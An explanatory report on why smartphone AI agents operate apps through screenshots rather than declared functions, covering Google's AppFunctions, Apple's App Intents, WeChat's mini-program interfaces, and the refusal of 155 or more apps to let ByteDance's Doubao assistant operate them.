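# Why phone-use agents work from screenshots instead of APIs, and how well they handle visually rich, changing apps

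## What a phone-use agent sees and what it can do

A phone-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a smartphone for a user. The user describes the task in ordinary words, such as booking a ride to the airport or repeating last week's grocery order. The agent then opens the apps, finds the buttons, fills in the fields, and stops when the task is done or only the user can continue. It is built around a multimodal model, which takes both images and text as input. Most of these agents work from screenshots, responding to each one with a tap, a swipe or typing.

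Programs more often communicate through an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that one program offers for others to call. Earlier phone assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant relied on system-level APIs (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024, *SPA-BENCH*, a benchmark of smartphone agents), which limited them to tasks that someone had built in beforehand. Google's help page *Create calendar events & ask about your schedule* still offers Assistant users model phrases like "Add an event called Birthday Dinner." In principle, an agent that operates the screen needs no such preparation from the app's maker, which is most of its appeal.

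### The loop

In each step, the agent observes the phone, chooses an action and performs it. The next step starts from whatever the phone then shows. The model only chooses the action. The software around it, called the harness, captures the screen, assembles the model's input, parses the model's reply and carries out the action. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), for instance, the harness sends each action to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for controlling an Android phone from a computer.

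vivo AI Lab, part of the Chinese phone maker vivo, writes the loop as a formula in its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026). Slightly simplified, it is:

$$(c_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid P,\; g,\; H_t,\; o_{t-K+1}, \dots, o_t)$$

Here π is the model. At step *t* it receives a system prompt *P* listing the permitted actions and the rules, the user's goal *g*, a history *H* of the text and action from every earlier step, and the last *K* screenshots, *o*. It returns text *c*, containing its reasoning and a summary of progress, and one action *a*.

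The agent keeps all of its old text but only a few screenshots, because screenshots lengthen the input and raise the cost. It therefore loses a price shown on an older screen unless the model wrote it down at the time, and BlueLM-GUI has a `take_notes` action for this. Other harnesses make similar choices. The one in *Trace2World* (2026) supplies the three most recent screenshots, the list of past actions, and an error message if it rejected the last action.

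Each action is a short structured message. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), the model must return exactly one per step as a JSON object, which is a line of text with named fields. BlueLM-GUI has fourteen actions. Half are basic inputs: click, double-click, type, press a system button, swipe, drag, and hold. A few combine several steps. `open` takes a description of the kind of app the task needs and has the phone find one, and `set_scroll_widget` turns a wheel picker to a given value. The rest let the agent wait, end the task, ask the user a question, or hand the phone back, which the lab wants it to do before a payment or a deletion.

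### One calendar entry, four ways in

An agent can operate an app through app functions, system commands, screen text or screenshots. An app function is a named action that an app declares so that an agent can call it without using the app's screens. A system command is a typed instruction to the operating system, which returns text. Screen text is the operating system's structured description of the elements on screen, which developers also call the accessibility tree or UI tree. An agent that reads it can act on an element by its number. An agent that uses screenshots gets a picture of the screen and touches positions in it.

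The request "Add Mom's birthday party to my calendar for next Monday at 6 PM" can serve as an example for all four. It comes from *Overview of AppFunctions*, Google's Android Developers documentation for declared functions. Suppose the user makes the request on Wednesday, 2 December 2026, so next Monday is 7 December.

| Way in | What the agent receives | What it sends | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
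| App function | Descriptions of the functions on offer, then the finished event | One function call | 1 |
| System command | Text output from a terminal | Typed commands | 3 |
| Screen text | A list of elements on the screen | Actions on listed elements | 11 |
| Screenshot | A picture of the screen | Touches at positions, and typing | 11 |

The counts leave out the closing "finished" message. The first count comes from Google's example, and the other three are estimates for a typical phone and calendar app. A different app might need a few more or fewer touches.

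An agent has little to do when it can call an app function. Google's example function is `createCalendarEvent(title, startDateTime)`. The model reads the function's description, converts "next Monday at 6 PM" to 2026-12-07T18:00, and calls the function. The calendar app then returns the new event, which confirms that it was created. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast for a Google Calendar meeting, where a single call replaces opening the calendar, finding the day, filling in the form and saving it.

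A command-line agent sees only terminal text. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on Android this way, with instructions to look up what exists, act, and then check the result. For the calendar entry, the first command gets the phone's date and a list of its calendars. The second writes the event with `content insert --uri content://com.android.calendar/events`, followed by the title, the calendar's number, the time zone, and the start in milliseconds since 1970 (1796666400000 on a phone set to UTC). Android's calendar store also requires an end time, which the user never gave, so the agent has to make one up. Google's example function does not require one. The third command reads the event back. The shell can treat the apostrophe in "Mom's" as a quotation mark, and Gu and colleagues give quoting errors as one reason the model GPT-5.3 Codex did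 worse with bare commands than with helper tools.

By screen text the job turns into form-filling. baremobile, a JavaScript library on GitHub, gives the agent a trimmed list of elements, each with a reference number. The calendar's front page might contain a line like `Button "New event" [ref=5]`, to which the agent replies `tap(5)`. The whole path might run:

1. Open the calendar app.
2. Tap "New event".
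3. Type the title.
4. Open the date field.
5. Choose the 7th.
6. Confirm the date.
7. Open the time field.
8. Choose 6.
9. Choose PM.
10. Confirm the time.
11. Save.

A screenshot agent goes through the same eleven actions, but without a list of what's on the screen. It has to find the plus sign in the picture and return a position, for example `{"action": "click", "coordinate": [915, 880]}` on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 each way. Turning "press New event" into that pair of numbers is called grounding. Google is building this approach into Android as well. In Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, a preinstalled assistant operates an app without any changes by the app's maker. It captures screenshots of the app, infers what to do, and sends taps, swipes and text to the app on a virtual display in the background.

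In practice, agents often combine the last two routes. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ten representative systems, of which six use only screenshots and four also use the accessibility tree. According to the paper, they all use screenshots because screenshots are easy to obtain and work across apps and devices.

The count of eleven steps depends on the actions the harness allows. BlueLM-GUI's typing action selects a field and fills it in one step. The one in *Trace2World* types only into a field that already has the cursor, so entering the title takes two steps. That harness also counts rejected actions and the closing message as steps. Step counts from different harnesses are therefore weak evidence of which agent is more efficient. But working through the screen generally takes more steps than using the command line on other tasks too. Gu and colleagues show one agent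 deleting a video from the Movies folder in seven screen steps and another doing it in three commands (list the files, delete one, list them again).

### Taps that travel as tool calls

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which agents discover and call tools. Those tools can either bypass an app's screens or operate them, depending on what the developer provides. Google presents its app functions, which bypass the screens, as the mobile equivalent of MCP tools. An app's maker can also bypass the screens by offering functions from its own servers over MCP, an option that Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* recommends for reaching other platforms too. Anthropic's *android mcp* page, however, describes a connector that an outside developer can plug into Claude, with tools named Click, Snapshot, LongClick, Swipe, Type, Drag and Press. An agent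 that calls Click still has to find the button, and the app still receives a touch.

You also can't tell from the format of a function call whether an agent is working through the screen or an API. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) reproduces the system prompt for GUI-Owl-1.5, a model trained to operate screens. The prompt includes a function named `mobile_use`, whose description begins "Use a touchscreen to interact with a mobile device". The use of ADB is also ambiguous, since the same connection can carry a tap or a direct write to the calendar. Gu and colleagues had to forbid screenshots, screen text and taps to keep their command-line agents off the screen.

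Google's ARTEMIS is a harder case. It is an open-source system for automating Android, which Google released on 9 September 2026 according to King of Computer Media's *Google open-sources ARTEMIS* (2026), and it lets coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex drive a real phone over MCP. The project's documentation, which CodeKK's *artemis* page reproduces, names five MCP tools in its sample configuration:

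- `mobile_run_task`
- `mobile_manage_task`
- `mobile_get_device_state`
- `mobile_inspect_trace`
- `mobile_diagnose`

The assistant that calls ARTEMIS handles the Mom's party task by making one call to `mobile_run_task` with the request in plain English, without issuing any taps itself.

Behind that call, a second agent runs the ordinary loop. It locates elements through the accessibility tree and text recognition, uses visual models where an app draws a custom interface, and then taps. The fast profile takes about 3 to 5 seconds per step, so eleven touches would take between half a minute and a minute. The careful profile takes 15 to 40 seconds per step, so the same touches would take roughly three to seven minutes. The agent can also use ADB for diagnostics, so a run may not rely on screen control alone. The calendar app has not declared any functions, and the agent operates it by touch.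 ARTEMIS is therefore still screen control, but the caller can request a whole task with one function call, so the task counts as one step only for the caller.

Zhang and colleagues treat wrappers like this as a point where the two approaches converge. Their example is an accounting program with a function `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`, which may still operate the old dialog boxes in the background. The wrapper is convenient for developers, but Zhang and colleagues note that it depends on interface elements that can change. This suggests a simple way to classify any tool, by whether it would keep working if the app's maker moved the Save button. A declared app function would keep working, while a wrapped tap might miss or have to find the button again.

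### Three meanings of "capability gap"

People who say phone-use agents have a capability gap may be making any of three comparisons, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Sometimes they mean doing the same task through a different interface, as with one call instead of eleven touches. A clean measurement would keep the model and the task fixed and change only the interface. Gu and colleagues come fairly close, since they used the same tasks, automatic checks and metrics for both kinds of agent. But the command-line agents ran on large commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect of the interface can't be separated from the effect of the model's strength.

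Others mean a comparison between an agent and a person on the same task. Chen and colleagues had people carry out every task in their benchmark, with one action between each pair of screenshots, and counted the human actions as the "golden steps". Dividing the agent's steps by that number gives a step ratio. They compute it only for tasks that the agent completed, so an agent could fail most of the benchmark and still have an excellent ratio. The human count is also a bit idealised, since the annotators had instructions to avoid irrelevant actions.

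An agent that scores well on a benchmark may still fail in everyday use. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, vivo AI Lab argues that test environments cannot reproduce what causes most failures in real use: CAPTCHAs, pop-up ads, account states, unstable networks, and the many versions of large apps in circulation. An agent could add Mom's party to the calendar on every test phone, for example, and still get stuck on the user's own because the calendar opened on an advertisement. The lab trains on hundreds of real phones, so it has a stake in this argument, but phone users will recognise these problems. Gu and colleagues raise a separate problem with the choice of tasks. Designers built the existing benchmarks around what tapping can do, so requests like "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?" tend not to appear.

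## Why most app functions cannot be called directly

One function call puts Mom's party in the calendar, while a screenshot agent needs about eleven touches. Building screenshot agents anyway takes some justifying, and the argument for them has five premises:

1. An outside agent, meaning one that the app's maker did not build, can call only a few of the things an app does.
2. Users can do nearly everything from the screen, so an agent that operates the screen can reach nearly everything too.
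3. The agent can use the screen without any work or consent from the app's maker.
4. The picture of the screen carries information that tasks need and that screen text lacks.
5. Models can read and operate the picture reliably enough.

Premises 1 to 3 are about access, so they support an agent that reads screen text as much as one that looks at screenshots. Only premise 4 favours screenshots. Premise 5 depends on how good the models are, so the answer changes as new models come out.

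Most of the argument depends on premise 1, because an agent that could call everything an app does would rarely need to look at the screen. Google, Apple and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, spent 2026 trying to make that premise false. Each opened a way for apps to offer functions to an AI assistant.

### How an Android app offers a function

Google's system is called AppFunctions and runs on Android 16 or later. Android Developers explains it with a function named `createTask`, which takes a title and, if the user gave them, a due time and a location. It works like this:

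1. The developer writes the function in the app's code and marks it with the annotation `@AppFunction`. A comment above it explains in ordinary English what the function does and what each input means.
2. A Google software library collects the marked functions and generates a schema, a machine-readable list of what the app offers.
3. Android reads the schema and adds the functions to an index on the phone.
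4. An agent that holds the permission `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` searches the index and gets the descriptions. The developer's comment now serves as the model's instructions.
5. The user asks for a reminder to pick up a package at work at 5 PM. The model picks `createTask` and fills in the three inputs. The app then runs its own code and returns the finished task.

In a longer version of the example, for a note-taking app, if the agent supplies neither a title nor content, the function returns an error message explaining that it needs one of them. An agent working from screenshots might instead have to work out why the Save button is greyed out.

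Most agents can't get past the fourth step. In May 2026 Gemini, Google's assistant, could use AppFunctions only in a private preview with trusted testers. While the feature is experimental, Google gives only a limited number of apps and system agents access to the whole chain, and the documentation gives this as the reason the phone's agent won't call some developers' finished functions. Developers can register for an early access programme, but registering alone doesn't give them access.

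For testing, a developer can connect a computer to the phone and use typed commands to list and run an app's functions. In principle, an agent with the same connection could do this too. But it wouldn't work with an app that has declared no functions, and ordinary users don't keep their phones connected to a computer with developer tools.

Some functions did reach the public early. When Google introduced the system at the start of 2026, owners of Samsung's Galaxy S26 could ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini would call a function in Samsung's Gallery app and show the photos itself. Gemini could also use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. These are fairly easy cases commercially, because no company loses a sale when an assistant does something like write a shopping list.

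The most recent expansion came on 28 October 2026, when Google announced a platform for connecting apps to Gemini and Google Search (Mistry and Lowe, 2026, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place*). Developers can connect their apps through AppFunctions, which Google also calls Android MCP, or from their own servers. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that over 50 integrations already exist and that the preview starts with developers in the United States. Google gave no date for general availability, according to *Google Android Dev Summit Unveils New Tools for AI Agents, Foldables* (AndroidGuys, 2026).

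The number of Android apps offering AppFunctions to Gemini may be much lower than fifty, because that figure is not a count of apps with functions an agent can call. *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini & Search* (Li, 2026) lists Adobe, Dropbox, Instacart and OpenTable among the existing connections, and an assistant can reach services like these over the internet without using the app on the phone.

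Gemini can also operate some apps by touch. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports 114 apps approved for this on the stable version of Android 17 as of 12 November. The two totals don't measure the same thing, because an integration may offer only one or two actions, but both are tiny compared with the number of apps in Google's store.

### App Intents on the iPhone

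Apple's equivalent is App Intents. The developer describes the app's actions as "intents" and its content, such as an order or a booking, as "entities". Siri AI, the assistant in iOS 27, matches the user's request to an intent and runs it. During a ride, a user can say "change the ride address", and Siri identifies the app.

Until November 2026 this worked only for kinds of action that Apple had defined in advance, such as those in calendars or reminders, so an app's unusual features were left out. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jordan Morgan, who complained of having to squeeze apps "into boxes Apple picked".

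Apple removed that restriction on 3 November with a developer preview in the test version of iOS 27.3. Any app can now offer custom actions, and Apple's examples include checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. Developers can also add "skills", which are text files that explain how to combine several actions. Federico Viticci, also quoted by Tsai, found a tool in the test software that lets Siri load a skill's instructions only when a request needs them.

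This gives much wider access than Android does, but iPhone users don't have it yet. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers can test internally now and submit apps to the App Store from spring. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) also lists restrictions in the European Union, daily limits, and future charges for heavier use. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026) reports a cap of about 40 actions per app, which is plenty for a to-do list, but a bank or a large shop could easily need more.

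Custom actions may also work less well than the kinds Apple defined. According to Apple's documentation, as quoted in a developer's forum post from before the November preview, *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, Siri AI works better with intents that fit a known schema. The preview may have narrowed that difference, but the extent won't be known until people use it.

Siri can't call an app's action unless the developer has declared it. A developer's newsletter, *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026*, describes App Intents as the only supported way for Siri to call into another company's app. Apple is also offering these actions to Siri AI, but this report is about agents from other companies. Steve Troughton-Smith, another developer in Tsai's collection, expects agents such as Claude or Codex to benefit from the skill files as well. These agents may well be able to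 read the files, but reading the instructions for an action doesn't give an agent permission to run it.

### WeChat's mini programs

WeChat is a Chinese messaging and payment app that also hosts mini programs, small apps that open inside it. Crossing the River's *4 Million Mini-Programs, One AI Agent* reports 4 million mini programs and 1.4 billion monthly users. An assistant that could call functions in all of these programs would cover a large part of daily life in China without using screenshots.

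Tencent began opening that route on 8 June 2026. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) reports that the food delivery company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi and the travel platforms Trip.com and Tongcheng announced they would take part. TMTPost's *WeChat Opens AI Ecosystem to Mini-Program Developers* (2026) also lists KFC and the retailer JD.com among more than ten major partners. Later that month, a small number of users got access to WeChat's assistant, Xiaowei, which can order takeout or a taxi, book a hotel and track a parcel, according to Zheng's *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout* (2026).

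The assistant calls "atomic interfaces", WeChat's counterpart to app functions. When one finishes, its reply can name the interface to call next, so a mini program can guide the assistant through the steps of an order. But on 3 July, according to WeChat's developer changelog, *更新日志* (2026), WeChat barred atomic interfaces from using twenty of its built-in operations. Five involve payment, and others include choosing an address, scanning a code, picking a photo and making a phone call.

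Most of the twenty normally require a person to choose or confirm something on the screen. WeChat still allows them on an ordinary mini program page, and in the same update it gave developers a way to pass the user from the assistant to such a page. The assistant can therefore put the noodles in the basket by calling functions, and the user pays on a screen. In this design, even a mini program whose developer cooperates fully has steps that function calls can't complete.

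Tencent also requires participating developers to give authorization, according to Cheng (2026) in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*. Developers can connect through an automatic mode or a developer mode. If the automatic mode works as its name suggests, the number of connected mini programs could grow quickly from the first ten or so, though in mid-July WeChat was still adding tools for developers to test their own integrations. As with Siri, the functions are for the platform's own assistant, so a start-up's phone-use agent can't call them just because Xiaowei can.

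### Why Google built screen automation as well

Google introduced AppFunctions and its own screen automation in the same announcement because, it said, "not every interaction has a dedicated integration yet". Screen automation requires what Google calls "zero code" from the developer, and it began with food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing in the United States and Korea. InfoQ's *Google Unveils AppFunctions to Connect AI Agents and Android Apps* describes it as a fallback for apps that don't support AppFunctions.

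Google wants developers to adopt AppFunctions and has an incentive to emphasize its coverage, so this admission is decent evidence for premise 1. The word "yet" implies that Google expects the gap to shrink. Google's *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences* tells developers that AppFunctions gives them more control over how their app works with the assistant. Gemini can already navigate some apps by touch, so the choice for those apps' developers is now partly how an agent uses their app, not only whether one does.

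Missing functions are a bigger problem for tasks that span several apps. Android Developers gives the example of a request to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent needs a search function from the email app and an add function from the list app. Suppose each app had a 50% chance of offering the right function, independent of the others. Function calls alone could then complete only a quarter of two-app tasks and an eighth of three-app tasks. An agent that can also use the screen only has to tap through the steps that lack a function.

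### Speed and safety against reach

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft compared agents that call APIs with agents that operate graphical interfaces. They based the comparison on how each kind of agent works and ran no tests of their own. They argue that function calls are faster, more reliable and more secure, while screen control offers broader coverage and more flexibility.

The speed advantage is the easiest to accept because every extra step requires another model run. Better models can make each step faster, but they can't reduce the number of touches from eleven to one.

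On reliability, Zhang and colleagues point out that designers make screens for people, with redundant elements and distractions, and that errors build up over many steps. The calendar task gives a feel for the second problem. If each touch has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never recovers from a mistake, the chance of getting all eleven right is

$$0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$$

At 95% per touch, the chance of success falls to about 0.57. Real agents notice some of their mistakes and go back, so this estimate is too low. A function call can also fail, because the model can still work out the wrong Monday. But it has fewer steps that can fail, and a redesign of the app's screens won't break it.

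The security argument for function calls is that a developer can protect each function separately, with its own access rules and usage limits, whereas an agent controlling the screen may press something destructive. For example, an agent that can only call `createTask` can't empty anyone's inbox. This seems right, though it depends a lot on which functions an app offers. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* raises nearly the opposite concern about function calls, that an assistant could pick the wrong contact or buy the wrong thing in the background because nobody checks each step. Zhang and colleagues themselves count visibility as a strength of screen control, since the user can watch the taps and step in.

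An API agent can use only the functions that developers have exposed, while a screen agent can try anything with a visible control, including features released yesterday. Zhang and colleagues say missing functions are particularly common on phones because mobile developers often restrict outside access to keep control of their own ecosystems, but they give no figures. The small, invitation-only programmes of 2026 are consistent with this claim, although a new system would start small even if every developer supported it.

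A single task can also use both approaches. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank that checks a customer's credit score through an API and then has to update a separate customer database. If the database has no API, an agent can update it through its screens. This makes the case for screen control stronger than premise 1 alone suggests, because an agent needs the screen if even one step of a task has no API.

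### Whether cheap code would close the gap

A sceptic can reply that the shortage of programming time described in premise 1 is temporary, because coding agents can read an app's source code and write the missing functions. Every app could therefore have them before long. Google already distributes a "skill", a package of instructions for coding agents to find app features worth offering, write the functions, rewrite the comments so that models understand them, and supply commands for testing. On its developer blog, Google (2026) promotes the skill as an easy way to generate AppFunctions.

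The sceptic is probably right that making an app's functions callable takes little programming work. In the note-taking example, `createTask` checks its inputs and passes them to the code the app already uses to save tasks. A coding agent should be able to write that kind of wrapper easily, and a skill for Siri is only a text file. If programming time were the only obstacle, premise 1 might soon stop being true.

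But restricted access, rather than programming time, held most developers back in 2026. An Android developer could finish the functions in an afternoon and still have no assistant to call them, because Google hadn't admitted the app. Google can lift that restriction at any time, so it is a weak long-term reason to use screenshot agents.

The app makers' own interests are a more lasting obstacle. A coding agent can write an ordering function, but the company decides whether to publish it, and to whom. Android Authority raises the possibility that apps become background utilities, with users no longer caring which service completes a task. That would be a serious loss for a delivery company, because an assistant calling a function can skip the brand, offers and promoted restaurants that people see when they open the app. The assistant's owner may also be a competitor. *China Tech Giants Battle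 to Build the Ultimate AI Concierge* (Guan, Gu and Yang, 2026) describes Tencent, Alibaba and the phone makers as racing to control how users interact with technology.

This reply has limits, because Meituan, JD.com and Didi joined WeChat's first trial even though they have plenty to lose from becoming someone else's back end. The likely reason, given in the developer's newsletter on Apple's conference, is that an app without declared actions is invisible to an assistant that many people will use first. Companies that hold back also lose money, and they lose more as the assistant gets more popular.

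So app makers will most likely open up selectively, offering common actions to assistants with a large audience and withholding whatever earns them the most or carries the most risk. Some developers already want finer control over who can call what. In Tsai's collection, Anders Borum asks Apple for a way to offer an action to Siri AI alone, though his reasons are technical. If makers do open up selectively, premise 1 will weaken first for Gemini, Siri and Xiaowei on everyday tasks. It will hold much longer for independent agents, and for the settings and features that few people ask for. Independent agents would still depend on the screen, and a company that withholds its ordering function to keep customers inside its app has the same reason to object when an agent taps through the order.

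## Whether apps allow an agent to operate their screens

Premise 3 is that an agent can use an app's screen without any work or consent from the app's maker. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried this with paying customers. Its Doubao Phone Assistant comes installed on a phone, reads the screen, and taps and types in other companies' apps. The assistant lost access to WeChat within three days of the launch of the first phone that included it.

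### The preview phone

ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025, with a preview version of the assistant. A user could ask for a milk tea, and the assistant would open a delivery app, find the drink, choose a shop and leave the payment to the user. The finance blog 深蓝财经 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*, gives the order of what followed:

- **2 December:** WeChat began logging out some users after the assistant had operated it, with a warning about an abnormal login environment.
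- **3 December:** ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, then obstructed some logins and asked users to prove they were human, and some bank apps displayed risk warnings.
- **5 December:** ByteDance restricted the assistant in finance apps, games and apps that reward users for activity. It also proposed writing rules together with app makers.

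WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have reacted. This is plausible because such controls detect software posing as a person, which roughly describes a phone-use agent. If so, an app can block an agent before anyone at the company has decided to.

Many other apps kept working. *China Entrepreneur* magazine (2026), in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, reports that 90% of frequently used apps came to support the assistant's screen control. The article gives no source for the figure and is very favourable to ByteDance, and "support" may only mean that the app's maker hadn't blocked the assistant. But some owners came to rely on the assistant, and told the magazine they were no longer used to ordering food by hand.

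The consumer version came out on 14 September 2026, with phone control as a beta feature, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). The first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. On the older M153, the assistant stopped hailing taxis and ordering takeout from 14 September. This time ByteDance itself had switched those features off, under a new set of rules.

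### What an app can declare

App makers use the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) to state what the Doubao phone assistant may do in their apps. They can forbid all automation or only certain operations, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, as 董 (2026) explains in *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择*. The permissions can also differ by page and by intended action, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant*. For example, a delivery company could let the assistant search menus and fill the basket but keep it off the page for cancelling orders. Makers who don't want to set this up themselves can email ByteDance.

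When the assistant tries to act in an app, a policy module checks which agent is making the request, the phone's safety rules, what the app's maker has declared, and what the user has authorised. The phone's system software then enforces the decision at the point where an agent gets access to the screen or to input. This matters because a model can misread or ignore an instruction to leave an app alone. The system also logs each request, with the time, the screen, the rule that applied and the result.

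What happens to a maker that never replies depends on the date:

| App maker's position | During the notice period, 14 September to 14 October 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The assistant can operate the app | The assistant can operate the app |
| Did not reply | The assistant stays out | ByteDance opens the app gradually, by level of risk |
| Refused | The assistant stays out | The assistant stays out |

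ByteDance's own apps and the phone's built-in apps, such as the calendar, worked throughout those thirty days. After the notice period, app makers can still refuse to let the agent operate their apps, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

*China Entrepreneur* compares SAEP to robots.txt, the file that websites use to state which pages search engines may collect. The basic idea is similar, but robots.txt applies to every crawler that visits, while SAEP covers one company's assistant. An app maker that objects to phone-use agents in general would have to refuse each one separately. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sees a standard declaration as a way to cut the cost of negotiating over millions of apps. He told the state broadcaster CCTV, in 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), that turning one company's proposal into an industry standard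 will require guidance from the authorities.

### The refusals

When the notice period ended on 14 October, ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused. Early reports counted 151. By late that evening the list had 155 entries, as *Shanghai Securities News* reported in 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026).

| Company, with affiliated apps | First count | Updated count |
|---|---|---|
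| Tencent | 65 | 66 |
| Alibaba | 23 | 23 |
| Kuaishou (short video) | 14 | 14 |
| Meituan | 11 | 11 |
| All others | 38 | 41 |
| **Total** | **151** | **155** |

Tencent and Alibaba account for 57% of the longer list. Their share may be higher in practice, because ByteDance marked both companies' entries "including but not limited to", according to *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (*Beijing News*, 2026). The rest of the list includes the shopping app Pinduoduo, several banks, the three big telecom operators, and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi.

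Most of the 155 apps that refuse the agent rank near the top of the download charts, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. They are a tiny share of the millions of apps available, but together they cover messaging, shopping, food delivery, maps and banking. Comparing prices across shops was one of the attractions of the first phone, but Taobao and Pinduoduo both refuse the agent. Users can still use all of these apps by hand.

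According to 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026), the list had grown to 166 entries by 22 October, and the 22 new apps included Air China, the jobs site Zhaopin and Didi. The total rose by less than 22, probably because ByteDance had merged the finance apps into a single category. ByteDance now keeps the assistant out of banking, payment and credit apps on its own initiative, instead of waiting for their makers to object.

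Didi and Meituan are on the list even though both had signed up for WeChat's trial of callable functions, so they don't object outright to an assistant ordering a ride or a meal. In that trial they choose which functions to offer and to whom, which they can't do when an agent taps through their screens.

### Reasons to refuse

ByteDance's list doesn't include each app maker's reasons, so most published explanations are journalists' inferences. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, groups these explanations by type of app. Social apps hold private messages and accounts, shopping apps handle orders and refunds, banks have to verify identity, and games have to prevent cheating.

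The worry about accounts and money looks sincere, because the companies that build the agents act on it too. ByteDance bars its own assistant from finance apps, and even the first version left payment to the user. In February 2026, according to DoNews's *豆包手机助手* news page, ByteDance dismissed reports of a security hole in its assistant as a smear campaign, but also said it had upgraded the assistant's protections.

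Liability is harder to settle. According to CCTV, nobody has yet established who is responsible if malware gets into an authorised agent or private data leaks. Ge Jiangqiu, a law professor at Fudan University, argues in *China Entrepreneur* that the agent only assists the user or acts for them, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user. On that view, a noodle order placed by the agent is the user's order. But if the agent orders twenty portions by mistake, the user will want a refund, and the delivery company has to handle the complaint regardless of whose order it legally was.

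Games have the best reason to refuse agents. An agent that plays a match or collects rewards continuously harms other players, and the user can't consent for them. Tencent's games division bans unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins and systems.

Such a ban may also affect people who use the app by hand. On 24 September, owners of the NaviX Ultra reported that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said that its assistant had performed no operations in Tencent's games, and the cause remained unconfirmed in mid-October. If the game was reacting to the phone itself, users could lose access to an app just because they have a capable agent installed.

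Competition explains the refusals by DeepSeek and Kimi better than security or fairness does. Both are AI assistants, so they have no purchases to protect or competitive games to keep fair. But if they allowed Doubao to operate them, it could use them as parts of its own service and keep the user for itself. Tencent and Alibaba also have their own assistants to promote, so competition probably influenced them too, alongside their security worries. 深蓝财经 reports that Tencent is also working with phone makers such as Honor to let a phone's assistant call some of WeChat's functions with authorisation.

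### Whether the user's permission is enough

The opposing argument is that the choice belongs to the user, so someone who may order a taxi by tapping shouldn't need Didi's permission to have software do it. Chinese lawyers discuss this as the question of "dual authorisation", or whether an agent needs consent from both the user and the app.

*China Entrepreneur* quotes five law scholars, all of whom put the user's authority first. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University says that requiring authorisation from both the user and the app would restrict everyday use and sharply raise the industry's costs. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University says permission given through the phone's system settings is legally valid without the platform's permission. Zhai Wei of East China University of Political Science and Law argues that access doesn't require the app's authorisation, because the law already lets users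 move their data between apps.

The magazine quotes no scholar on the other side, so this is weak evidence of what legal experts generally think. Zhai's argument also fits some tasks better than others. A right to take your order history elsewhere supports an agent that reads the history much more than one that places new orders, because ordering changes things on the company's side. The general case for user choice is strongest where only the user bears the consequences, as with changing a setting or searching a menu, and weakest in a multiplayer game.

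In practice, ByteDance has largely conceded that app makers can refuse to let an agent operate their apps. Under SAEP, a maker's explicit refusal overrides the user's wishes, but if the maker doesn't reply, the user's wishes still decide by default.

### Google's approved list

Google, by contrast, lets Gemini operate only the apps on its own list, which its servers send to phones. Each entry pairs the app's system name with its signing certificate, a cryptographic proof of who published it, so only the official Play Store version qualifies. Siddiqui found that in India, the list includes the delivery apps Zomato and Blinkit but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto.

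Gemini taps through the task on a virtual screen, so the user's own screen stays free. It stops before checkout so the user can confirm. When Siddiqui asked it to order from Zomato, it filled the cart and left the payment to him.

The list has grown quickly. Gemini's automation started in March 2026 with six apps, including Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks, and in July Google said there were more than 40. Siddiqui's November total was 134, but 20 of those entries are tests in an experimental version of Android, and some of the others, including Microsoft Word and Outlook, don't work yet.

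After the notice period, Doubao can eventually operate any app whose maker hasn't refused and whose risk ByteDance accepts, so it could cover far more apps than Google's short list. But Google's list may well be more useful for everyday errands, because it includes leading ride-hailing and food delivery apps, the kinds Doubao has lost.

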